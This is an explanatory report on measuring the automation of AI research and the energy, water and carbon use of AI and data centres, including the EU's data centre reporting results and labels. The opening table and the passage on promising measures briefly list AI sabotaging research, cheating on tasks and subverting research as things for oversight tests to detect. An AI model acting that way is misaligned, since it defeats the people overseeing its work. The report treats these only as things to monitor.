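| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| AI compared with humans and mixed teams on those tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests of whether oversight catches AI told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating on tasks | High | Low to moderate |
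| Yearly fall in compute needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Incidents in which AI tried to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
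| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Division of compute between activities | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Actions that AI may take without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. They did not collect the measures from any company, so nobody yet knows how the full set would work in practice. They recommend using several together because each has weaknesses. For example, the number of researchers may not fall as AI takes over their work. People may become more valuable while a few essential tasks still need them, so a company could automate most of its research and still hire more staff.

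Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting systems for governments, which might pass on only industry-wide totals. They name four promising measures: the division of compute, compute's share of research spending, AI involvement in high-stakes decisions and subversion incidents. The first two relate most closely to company growth.

Compute's share of research spending is the easier of the two to calculate:

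share = compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on compute for research, $3 billion on research staff and $1 billion on other research costs. Compute's share of research spending is 60 percent. If the next year's figures are $14 billion, $3.5 billion and $1.5 billion, the share rises to 74 percent. It would rise like this if AI agents took over work that new staff would otherwise have done, but also if the developer carried out a much larger training run or if chip prices rose. Data on how the developer divided its compute among different uses could help to tell these cases apart.

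### Separating automated research from ordinary growth

Chan and colleagues would divide a company's compute between evaluation, experiments, internal inference, external deployment and several stages of training. Internal inference means running models for the company's own staff, for instance as coding and research agents. External deployment means running them for customers. Both should rise together if a company is simply growing, but internal inference should rise much faster if it is automating its research.

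The invented figures below show two companies that start with the same 100 units of compute and both double it in a year.

| Use of compute | First year | Ordinary growth | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Experiments and evaluation | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Internal inference | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Customers | 45 | 90 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 200 |

Reports of total compute, or of chips held, would be identical for the two companies. But internal inference stays at 11 percent of the compute used for customers in the ordinary case and rises to 100 percent in the automated case. Officials would need the amounts as well as the ratio, because the ratio also rises when a company loses customers or finds a way to serve them with less compute.

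Research agents could use a large amount of compute. If a developer's agents wrote 100 trillion tokens in a year using a model with a trillion active parameters, they would use 2 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming two operations per parameter per token. That is twice the training compute threshold in California's law. If the agents were writing code and planning experiments, none of this compute would count towards the next model's training total.

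FLOP may also be the wrong unit for dividing compute between training and inference, because inference usually achieves lower utilisation. If a company assigns 100 chips to training at 40 percent utilisation and 100 identical chips to inference at 10 percent, training accounts for 80 percent of the FLOP but only half of the chips. Chip-hours for each type of chip would show more clearly where the company is putting its resources, and cloud bills and scheduling systems already record them.

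### Why the categories are hard to define

Companies already classify some compute in their accounts, which list the cost of serving customers separately from the cost of research. Chan and colleagues expect leading developers to track compute closely to control costs and plan capacity, so the main work would be labelling it by purpose. They suggest using software to tag each job submitted to a cluster and to sort the logs of internal agents and chats.

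Many computing jobs fit more than one category. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning are technically inference, but their purpose is training. A company that counted them as internal inference would seem to have automated far more of its research than one that counted them as training. Generating synthetic data is ambiguous in the same way. Internal use also includes work other than research. For example, the same coding agent may improve a training program and then fix a billing page.

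Staff use can also be hard to tell apart from customer use. If employees use the public version of a product, their research may be counted as external deployment, as may work by a contractor that pays for access. Some customers are also AI developers. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint, which thinks they probably include other developers training models on Claude's answers. Those developers' use counts as serving customers in Anthropic's figures, even though it contributes to AI research elsewhere.

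A workable rule would need to settle in advance how to classify ambiguous computing jobs. For example, it could classify each job by the purpose for which the company started it, count reinforcement learning attempts and synthetic data generation as training, and require the categories to add up to the company's total chip-hours. Requiring them to match the total would prevent a company from leaving out awkward jobs, but officials would still depend on the company to label those jobs honestly.

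The figures that companies publish voluntarily show the need for common definitions. Anthropic's prospectus states that Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Chan and colleagues cite Google's statement that AI generates 50 percent of its new code. The two companies may not be counting the same thing, and Google's figure is several months older. More code does not necessarily mean faster research. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, but this measure shows even less about automation because it rises whenever sales grow faster than staff numbers.

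### Should governments require these figures?

None of the main AI laws requires a developer to report how it divides its compute, and California's required summaries of internal risk need not include any of these measures. Developers' own safety policies already depend on similar judgements. For example, Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that could compress two years of past progress into one. A government could reasonably ask a company for the evidence behind its decision that it has not reached such a threshold.

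The most obvious objection to reporting how a company divides its compute is that it would show competitors how much compute the company has and how productively it uses it. Chan and colleagues note that many leading developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. Publishing only industry-wide totals would hide this information less well than it might in other sectors, because there are so few leading developers. If three companies reported a combined 60 units of internal inference, a company with 25 of those units would know that the other two had 35 between them.

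Companies might also understate automation if they feared that a high figure would lead to restrictions. Chan and colleagues suggest having outside organisations run staff surveys or collect data by a standard method. In surveys, researchers may overestimate how much a new tool helps them, then underestimate its help once they take it for granted. Software that tracks how researchers spend their time would be more objective, but it would raise privacy concerns among employees.

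A more basic problem is that most of the measures record automation after it has happened. Research could also stay slow while people still do one essential task, such as setting its overall direction, even if AI does everything else. Automating that last task could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the reported figures. Quarterly reports would shorten the delay, but officials who waited for a sharp rise in internal inference before deciding how to respond could still act too late.

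## How should energy and water use be measured?

Energy and water should be easier to measure than the automation of research, because meters already record both, but published figures vary widely. In *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates of the energy AI uses, figures for one short chatbot answer range from 0.03 to 3.3 watt-hours (Wh). Much of the disagreement comes from counting different equipment or different kinds of work, so a reporting form has to specify which of four levels it covers.

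| Level | Who can measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole site | Data centre owner | Capacity is not the same as use |
| AI's share of the site | Whoever runs the servers | The same machines also do other work |
| Training one model | Developer, with its cloud provider | Estimates often leave out equipment and failed runs |
| One query | Whoever serves the model | Queries differ enormously in size |

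### The whole site

A data centre's IT capacity is the electrical power it can supply to its computing equipment, measured in megawatts (MW). Its consumption is the energy it uses over a period, measured in megawatt-hours or gigawatt-hours (GWh). Consumption is usually well below what the capacity would allow, because owners install servers gradually and servers draw less power when they have less to do.

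The rest of the site's electricity goes mainly to cooling and power equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, so it would be 1.0 if all the electricity reached the computers. Google's data centres average 1.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives the example of a small data centre in an office building that uses half its electricity for cooling and power supply, which gives it a PUE of 2.

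Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT capacity, an average load of 70 percent and a PUE of 1.2. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so it uses

100 MW × 0.7 × 1.2 × 8,760 hours = about 736 GWh a year

An analyst who knew only the capacity and assumed full load would get 1,051 GWh, which is 43 percent too high. If the 100 MW were the power supply of the whole site instead of its IT capacity, the correct figure at the same load would be 613 GWh. A regulator should therefore collect metered consumption as well as capacity, and specify whether capacity means IT capacity or the whole site's power supply.

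Peak demand is the most power the site draws at any one time. The example site averages 84 MW but would draw 120 MW with every server at full load. Utilities build lines and substations for the peak, while annual consumption determines how much fuel power stations burn. The form also has to set the averaging period for the peak, because an hourly average would hide the sub-second swings that training causes.

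A utility's meter records only the electricity a site takes from the grid. If the example site generated 200 GWh a year from its own gas turbines, the meter would show 536 GWh. This gap is growing. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, explains that AI companies have turned to on-site generation, typically with natural gas, because they cannot get grid connections quickly enough. Operators would need to report grid purchases and on-site generation separately, and subtract any power they sell back to the grid.

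### What PUE leaves out

PUE measures how efficiently a building supports its computers, but not how much useful work the computers do. An idle server still draws power, and that power counts as computing energy. Cutting waste can therefore make the ratio worse. Suppose the example site, with an average of 70 MW for computing and 14 MW for everything else, switches off idle servers that draw 10 MW. Some cooling and power equipment must keep running, so the other load falls only to 13 MW. The site now uses 73 MW instead of 84 MW, but its PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.22.

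Maksimov recommends two additional measures, IT usage effectiveness and IT work capacity. The first applies the idea of PUE inside the server, where fans and power converters also use energy. The second is meant to measure how much computing the equipment can do. Few operators use either measure, and neither yet accounts for GPUs. Until they do, the chip-hours and utilisation figures that companies already track are probably the best guide to whether a site's servers are busy.

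### AI's share of the site

If a data centre runs only AI, its total energy and water use can be counted as AI's. But most AI training and inference takes place in mixed-use facilities, according to the French Ministry of Environment's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026), a roadmap it wrote with international standards bodies. The same GPUs and ordinary processors also handle other work there. In colocation data centres, only the tenants know what their servers are used for.

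One simple way to estimate AI's energy use is to count the electricity that AI servers use. Bahi cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that servers built for AI will account for 31 percent of the 565 terawatt-hours (TWh) that the world's data centres use in 2026, or about 175 TWh. But these servers can also run scientific simulations, and small AI models often run on ordinary servers. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that AI used 10 to 20 percent of data centre energy in 2024. AI's rapid growth since then may explain some of the difference, but the two figures may also measure different things.

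Reports also need a rule for splitting AI's energy use between training and inference. Suppose a server trains a model for 6 hours at 10 kilowatts, then answers customers for 18 hours at 5 kilowatts. Training takes up 25 percent of the time but uses 60 of the 150 kilowatt-hours, or 40 percent. The rule also has to cover how to divide the energy used by cooling and spare machines between the two activities.

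Google has shown that a company can measure AI's share of its energy use if it owns the buildings and runs the software. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's engineers matched each computing job to the machines that ran it and measured the power at those machines' power supplies. They did this only for the Gemini chatbot, but the method should work for other AI jobs. It would not work for a landlord who doesn't run the tenants' software, so a law that asked only building owners to report AI's share would get mostly guesses.

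### Training one model

Where nobody has metered a training run, researchers estimate its energy from chips and hours. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the footprint of open models, use

E = H × P × PUE ÷ 1,000

- E is the energy, in kilowatt-hours.
- H is the number of GPU-hours.
- P is the average power each GPU draws, in watts.

When a chip's power draw hasn't been measured, Raza and colleagues assume it is 60 to 80 percent of the rated maximum. Meta's two original Llama 3 models took 7.7 million GPU-hours in total. For H100 chips rated at 700 watts and a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.1, multiplying GPU-hours by power draw and PUE gives 3.6 to 4.7 GWh. At full rated power the result is 5.9 GWh, which Raza and colleagues would treat as an upper bound.

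The formula leaves out all of the server except the GPUs, so its result for Llama 3's training is not really an upper bound. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and found that figures for GPUs alone missed 41 to 45 percent of the power. Those servers were running inference, but if the share were the same for Llama 3's training, the total would be between 6.0 and 8.6 GWh, which is above the supposed maximum. A regulator that accepts estimates should therefore ask for the power of the whole server or require a standard correction.

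Estimates for leading closed models are even rougher. The Congressional Research Service cites 50 GWh for one large model. Ostrovsky compares training xAI's Grok 4 to powering a town of 4,000 Americans for a year. That would be about 17 GWh if it means household electricity, but around 300 GWh if it means all the energy Americans use, including fuel for transport and industry. Such comparisons are popular in press releases, but officials cannot add them together to get a total.

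The final training run is also a small part of a model's development. Ostrovsky reports that it took less than a quarter of research compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, dead ends and models that the companies never released. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard AI labels that would require developers to disclose only the energy used in the final run and make the rest optional. That would make models easier to compare, but it could miss most of the electricity used in development.

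The French Ministry of Environment notes that failed and incomplete runs are hard to attribute to a particular system. A government could count their energy use without attributing it if it asked each developer for the energy used for all research and development in a year, alongside the figure for each released model.

### One query

The most detailed figure for a chatbot comes from the Google study. Elsworth and colleagues found that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. They added up the energy used by every machine assigned to the app, including those running the smaller models that sort and check requests, and divided the total by the number of prompts.

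| Part of the system | Energy per prompt (Wh) |
|---|---|
| AI chips in use | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods or failures | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other building overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The figure would have been 0.10 Wh if it had counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres. The study leaves out training, data storage, the internet connection and the user's own device. It also covers only text, not image or video generation, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025).

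Google's median energy per prompt can't be used to calculate total consumption, which is the number of prompts multiplied by the mean, and Google did not publish the mean. To get the median, Google worked out the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt. If 60 percent of prompts went to a small model at 0.24 Wh and 40 percent to a reasoning model at 5 Wh, the median would be 0.24 Wh, but the mean would be 2.14 Wh.

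In 2023, the data scientist Alex de Vries made the often-quoted estimate of 3 Wh per query. He assumed a model that used all its parameters for every word, an exchange of about 1,500 words, and older chips running at full power. Maksimov compares this with a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI of 0.3 Wh. Epoch AI assumed a model that used only some of its parameters at a time, an exchange of about 400 words, and newer chips drawing about 70 percent of their maximum power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 Wh that year but did not explain what it covered.

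Measured energy use also depends on test conditions. Two benchmarks of the same open model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave about 0.3 and 1.7 Wh per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues point out that some benchmarks process one request at a time, while a commercial service handles many together and so keeps its chips busier.

Recent estimates of the energy used by an ordinary chatbot answer are much closer together. In a 2026 study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues calculated a median of 0.31 Wh, with half of the results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Bahi found that five estimates for mainstream services lay between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh is higher partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

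Other uses take far more energy, and the estimates are much less certain. Bahi adjusted published figures to cover the whole server and the building's overhead:

| Task | Typical energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 |
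| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |

The last row is based on The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 1,138 prompts he typed set off more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens and used an estimated 170 kilowatt-hours. About 96 percent of the tokens came from the agent re-reading its own earlier work. Re-reading takes less energy than processing new text, but no outsider knows how much less, which is why the range is so wide.

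*Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) makes a similar estimate from personal logs. Couch's median session used about 41 Wh and Hausfather's about 600 Wh, partly because Hausfather ran large data analyses with several agents at once. Sessions and prompts are therefore poor units for comparing people, let alone companies. Mytton notes in *Energy use of AI inference* that one request to an agent can set off a long chain of model and tool calls that the user doesn't see.

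Figures per query are useful for comparing the efficiency of similar services, but they are a poor guide to the load on the grid. Bahi calculates that a billion short answers a day need only about 14 MW of continuous power. If a billion people each gave agents ten tasks a day, the tasks would need about 63,000 MW, close to the average power that Gartner expects all data centres to use in 2026. Per-query figures also go out of date quickly. Google's median energy per query fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly because of better models. For planning, a government would learn more from each provider's total inference energy for the year, along with the number of tokens processed for each type of product.

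### Water

Withdrawal is the water a data centre takes from a river, well or public supply. Consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because the water evaporates in cooling towers. The rest is drained off to remove the minerals that evaporation leaves behind. Google consumes about 80 percent of what it withdraws. Withdrawal measures the demand on a town's pipes and treatment works, while consumption measures how much less water is left for everyone else.

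Google's water usage effectiveness (WUE) averaged 1.15 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour of computing energy in 2024. At that rate, the example site, whose computers use 613 GWh a year, would consume about 705 million litres a year and withdraw about 880 million. If a company reported WUE without saying whether it counted consumption or withdrawal, a reader's estimate of water use could be wrong by 25 percent. Multiplying WUE by the site's total energy instead of its computing energy would add another 20 percent.

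Power stations also use water, mainly for cooling, so Raza and colleagues use a total WUE that adds the water consumed in generating the electricity. If the power stations supplying the example site consume 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating its 736 GWh would consume about 1,470 million litres, twice what the site itself consumes. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt covers only water used at its data centres, which is one reason it is so far below earlier estimates of up to 50 millilitres.

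Counting only on-site water can make the wrong cooling system look better. Cooling with air instead of water can bring a site's WUE close to zero, but the Congressional Research Service cites a vendor's claim that water-cooled systems can use half as much electricity as air-cooled ones. An operator that switches to air may therefore use less water on site but more at the power station that supplies it. This can still be sensible if the data centre is in a dry region and the power station is not. Google plans to use air cooling at new sites where water is scarce.

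Water shortages are local, so water figures need to be local. One Google site, in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about 4,900 million litres of drinking-quality water in 2024, according to Raza and colleagues. Google's data centres accounted for nearly 30 percent of all water use in one Oregon city. Useful reports would give monthly withdrawal and consumption for each site and separate drinking water from recycled water.

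### Carbon

There are two standard ways to calculate the emissions from purchased electricity. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the site. The market-based method uses the emissions of the generators that the company has contracted with, so buying clean power lowers the reported figure. In 2024 Google's averages were 345 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour by the location-based method and 94 by the market-based method. If the example site had the same averages, its annual emissions would be about 254,000 tonnes by the location-based method and 69,000 tonnes by the market-based method.

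Location-based and market-based emissions figures can both be correct. The location-based figure is better for showing how much a data centre adds to demand on a polluting grid, while the market-based figure reflects the electricity the company has paid for. But market-based accounting lets a company count solar power generated at noon against electricity its servers use at night. Google's figure of 0.03 grams per prompt is market-based, and the location-based figure would be about 0.09 grams.

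Neither method covers fuel that a company burns itself. A site that replaced grid electricity with its own gas turbines would report lower emissions under both methods, even if its total emissions rose. Reports should therefore include direct emissions and state whether they count the manufacture of chips and servers. Google's figure includes about 0.01 grams per prompt for manufacturing, but most estimates leave it out.

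### Measurement standards

Site measures are the most settled. ISO, the international standards body, has had a standard definition of PUE since 2016, and Google uses an ISO category for its WUE. Standards for AI itself are newer, and the G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) lists the main ones.

| Document | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
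| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | Overview of environmental issues and possible measures | Technical report, July 2025 |
| CEN/CLC TR 18145 | European guidance on sustainable AI and ways to quantify its effects | Technical report, 2025 |
| ITU-T L.1801 / ETSI ES 204 135 | Method for assessing an AI system over its whole life | Standard, February 2026 |
| IEEE P7100 | Common measures of energy, water, carbon, materials and computing efficiency | Draft |
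| SCI for AI | Carbon emissions per unit of AI work | Ratified specification |

The two technical reports are background for future standards. ISO describes its report as "an overview" of the subject, so two companies could both follow it and still publish figures that are not comparable. The standard from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) covers much more, from raw materials to disposal, but it is designed for assessing individual AI systems and does not give governments a way to calculate a national total.

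IEEE P7100 would be the most useful for mandatory reporting because it includes methods for separating AI from other work on shared machines. If engineers agreed on one, regulators would not have to invent their own rule for dividing a server's electricity between activities.

The Green Software Foundation, which wrote SCI for AI, lets companies report emissions per token for language models and per FLOP for training. Watershed, which sells emissions-accounting software, proposed reporting emissions per million tokens in July 2026. This suits customers, who already pay by the token. But Couch estimates that a million tokens take 1,950 Wh as output, 390 Wh as new input and 39 Wh when re-read. A company whose customers use many agents, which re-read many tokens, could therefore report very low emissions per token while its total emissions grew.

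All of these documents are voluntary. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) note in *VERA* that the EU's AI Act calls for standards on reporting AI's resource use, but developers already have to document their models' energy consumption without such standards. Governments can collect data on sites before there is agreement on how to measure use per query or token, because the definitions for sites are older and the meters are already in place.

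## What has Europe's mandatory data centre reporting produced?

The European Union already collects most of these site measures. Article 12 of its Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of installed IT power demand, roughly what this field calls IT capacity. Owners and operators must publish a set of figures every year, except for trade secrets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) also requires them to send the data to a European database, even if they withhold it from the public. Reports are due by 15 May and cover the previous calendar year.

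### What operators must report

The regulation asks for 24 indicators, as well as the site's name, owner, location and type.

| Subject | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | IT power demand, total floor area, computer room floor area |
| Energy | Total use, use by IT equipment, battery capacity, services to the grid |
| Renewable energy | Total, and the amounts from certificates, long-term contracts and on-site generation |
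| Water | Total input, drinking water input |
| Heat and cooling | Heat reused and its temperature, server air temperature, refrigerants, days when cooling is needed |
| Computing | Capacity of servers, capacity of storage equipment |
| Data traffic | Incoming and outgoing bandwidth and traffic |

These figures give four ratios: PUE, WUE, the share of energy the site reuses as heat, and the share from renewable sources. The EU calculates WUE from the water a site takes in, whereas Google's published figure counts only water consumed, so the two are not directly comparable.

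### The first round

The first reports, covering 2023, were due on 15 September 2024. The European Commission hired the consultancy EY, the Austrian Institute of Technology and the Borderstep Institute, a German research group, to assess them. Their study for the Commission, *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU*, came out in July 2025 and used data received by 20 June. By then, 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres had reported, or 35 percent. Some summaries, such as the Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe*, give 36 percent.

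| Country | Estimated sites | Sites that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Cyprus, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia also reported nothing. Estonia sent ranges instead of numbers, which the researchers could not use.

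The response rate is an estimate, because no EU country could supply a full list of its data centres. The researchers took most of their totals from a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily. The directory includes some sites too small to have to report, which lowers the estimate, and omits others that should have reported, which raises it. At least 101 of the 770 reporting sites were below 500 kW.

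Governments caused some of the gaps. Germany and the Netherlands missed the deadline for passing on their data, and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. According to *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (Dietrich, 2025), an analysis for the data centre advisory firm Uptime Institute, 21 countries had still not passed the necessary national legislation at the end of January 2025. Three had not appointed the official through whom operators gain access to the database, so operators there could not report.

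The forms were also hard to complete. At a workshop the researchers held in March 2025, 75 percent of the 71 respondents rated the reporting scheme difficult or fairly difficult. The European database had no automatic checks, so it accepted impossible numbers.

### Missing and impossible values

About 97 percent of sites gave a usable figure for total energy and 91 percent for water, but only 73 percent gave the temperature of their waste heat. In one plausibility test, the researchers divided each site's energy use by its capacity to get the number of hours it would have had to run at full load. For 183 sites the result was implausible, typically below 50 hours or above 8,760, the number of hours in a year. Another 94 sites had a missing or implausible PUE. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute told reporters that some operators had entered more energy for their computers than for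 the whole building, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*.

The researchers judged 77 percent of the sites reliable overall. That seems generous, because they counted only 151 sites with unreliable values, while 183 failed the full-load test alone. Some odd values have legitimate explanations, such as a site opening late in the year and cooling nearly empty rooms. Others probably come from entering watts or megawatts in a field meant for kilowatts.

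Errors like these can distort the totals. The European Commission's study gives an average IT capacity of 17 megawatts (MW) per site and a median of 1.3 MW. About 720 sites reported a capacity, so that average implies a total of about 12 gigawatts (GW). The study's own total is 3.7 GW, presumably because the researchers left out some extreme values. France accounts for 35 percent of that total but only 17 percent of the energy use. At the reported PUEs, French servers would have run at about 14 percent of capacity on average and German ones at about 40 percent. Mistakes about capacity are a more likely explanation than a real difference in how the two countries use computers.

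### What the reports showed

The reporting sites used 14.1 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2023. The International Energy Agency puts consumption by all EU data centres at about 68 TWh in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The database evidently covered only about a fifth of the sector's electricity use, though the years differ and the larger figure includes sites too small to report.

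The average PUE was 1.36, weighted by energy use, so a typical site's PUE was higher. Sites above 10 MW averaged 1.21, while those between 500 kW and 1 MW averaged 1.64. Water intake per kilowatt-hour of computing energy mostly rose with site size. It was highest at the largest sites, at 0.70 litres, probably because many of them cool by evaporation. The overall average was 0.58 litres, excluding sites that reported zero, some of which may have cooling systems that use no water.

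Renewable sources supplied 86 percent of the energy, though this average also leaves out sites that reported no renewable energy. About 70 percent of the renewable energy was backed by guarantees of origin, which are certificates that generators can sell separately from the electricity. Another 29 percent was covered by long-term purchase contracts, and 0.2 percent was generated on site. Only 67 sites reported reusing heat, and together they reused about 1.9 percent of the energy that all reporting sites consumed.

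These results show that large sites lose less energy to cooling than small ones and that operators rarely reuse heat, but they are too incomplete to give a national total or a growth rate.

### The second round

Operators had to report their 2024 figures by May 2025. The European Commission publishes aggregated results on an online dashboard. Totals from different years are hard to compare, because large sites may report for the first time in a later round and operators may correct earlier errors. To measure growth, the Commission would have to compare only the sites that reported properly in both years.

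Techzine reports that Hinterholzer expects later rounds to bring more reports and better data. But Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) concluded that confidentiality concerns had compromised the second round. According to Dietrich, several of the largest cloud companies refused to report to the database or to the owners of buildings they rented. They feared publication because the Netherlands had put its operators' forms online. Publication let outsiders check the forms, and the Uptime Institute (2025) found that those Microsoft and Google filed for their own Dutch sites were incomplete or wrongly filled in.

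### The colocation gap

Colocation data centres made up 54 percent of the sites in the first round, and their owners know little about their tenants' servers. The regulation still requires them to collect figures on server capacity, storage and data traffic from their tenants and add them up. During the first two rounds, owners could give estimates if they could not get the data.

According to the Uptime Institute, some tenants refused to share data because they had no legal duty to do so. Some also rejected contract clauses that would have required it. Owners have no way to check the data that tenants do send.

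The measure of server capacity was also unclear. It is meant to count the standard test operations a server can perform per second. Dietrich reports that Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies, mistakenly asked its tenants for operations per second per watt, which measures efficiency. A server that performs 10,000 operations a second and draws 500 watts should count as 10,000, but on Equinix's instructions the tenant would have reported 20. The duty applies only to equipment installed after 6 June 2024, so the totals leave out older machines.

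The Uptime Institute proposed that server operators report the capacity of their servers directly to the database, with an anonymous identifier for each building. Tenants would then be legally responsible for their own figures, and officials could see how much computing a company does in rented buildings. To spare small tenants, the institute suggested a threshold of 200 or 250 kW of rated power, which usually means 80 to 150 kW in actual use. The threshold would need careful wording, because if it applied to each building separately, a company with 150 kW of servers in each of ten buildings would report nothing, despite having 1.5 MW in total.

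The industry has not agreed on this or any other solution. Dietrich describes behind-the-scenes disputes between cloud companies, colocation owners and businesses that run their own data centres, whose interests differ. Some tenants insist that compliance is solely the building owner's job. Some operators who answered the Commission's researchers wanted to drop the questions about customers' equipment. That would end the dispute, but it would also remove the only indicators of how much computing a site can do.

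### Grades from A to G

On 21 September 2026 the Commission published a regulation that would use the reports to give data centres public labels. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had two months to object but could not amend it. The database would issue the first labels by 15 August 2027 and renew them every year. Each label would grade a site's PUE and WUE from A to G. According to the National Law Review (2026), an A requires a PUE of 1.15 or less and a WUE of 0.1 or less, while a G means a PUE above 1.9 or a WUE above 1.0.

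The European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026) set the limit for a grade C in PUE at 1.35, so the first-round average of 1.36 would just miss it. A site can get very different grades for energy and water. For example, one that cools by evaporation might get an A for a PUE of 1.15 and a G for a WUE of 1.1. The Commission plans to accompany each label with a document explaining this trade-off and the effects of climate, size and age.

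The regulation would also require operators to measure computing energy closer to the servers, which would exclude losses in the equipment that delivers the power. Suppose a site uses 100 GWh a year and a meter upstream of that equipment shows 80 GWh going to its computers, giving a PUE of 1.25. If 77 GWh reaches the servers, its PUE would be 1.30 under the new rule, and its grade would fall from B to C under the draft's limits, although nothing in the building has changed. Analysts would therefore have to be careful when comparing results from before and after the change.

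The treatment of renewable certificates has been more contentious. At present a certificate counts regardless of the hour or season in which the power was generated. Where sufficiently detailed certificates were available, the March draft would have counted a certificate only if the power was generated in the same 15-minute period and electricity pricing zone as the site's consumption (Mondaq, 2026). The power plant would also have had to be no more than ten years old, except under contracts in place by 15 May 2026 (Mondaq, 2026).

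The final version seems looser. Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) describes conditions on time, place and age for a separate indicator of how far a site's purchases support new generating capacity. IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026) reports the criticism that annual certificates would still let a site running on coal or gas at night claim to be green. The label would at least show how much of a site's clean energy comes from certificates and how much from long-term contracts or its own generation. It would also count nuclear power in a new measure of low-emission energy.

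### Minimum standards

The labels do not require any site to reach a particular grade. The Commission is consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December 2026 and plans a proposal for the second quarter of 2027. It has asked which indicators to include and whether the standards should apply to existing sites as well as new ones. IO+ lists possible limits, including a PUE below 1.5 for existing sites and a WUE of no more than 0.4 by 2030. The average WUE in the first round was 0.58, so many sites would have to change how they cool their servers. Dietrich argued in 2025 that data from the second round would be too incomplete to support decisions on labels or minimum standards.

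Germany passed its own law, the Energy Efficiency Act, in 2023 without waiting for the EU. It requires reports from data centres of 300 kW or more, and operators that break the law face penalties. This may help to explain Germany's high response rate, though Germany also had more sites within its rules. The act sets performance limits too. Existing data centres must reach a PUE of 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. New ones must reuse part of their energy as heat within two years of opening. The required share starts at 10 percent for sites that open from July 2026 and rises to 20 percent for those that open from July 2028. The European Commission's researchers caution that meeting such targets depends on whether anyone nearby wants the heat. In the first round of reporting, German sites had an average PUE of 1.39, slightly worse than the EU average, but those figures predate the limits.

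### What the data leaves out about AI

None of the 24 indicators records whether a site runs AI. The database classifies sites by business model, so a colocation building full of AI chips is in the same category as one that hosts company websites. Annual totals cannot show the split between training and inference or the rapid swings in demand that worry grid operators.

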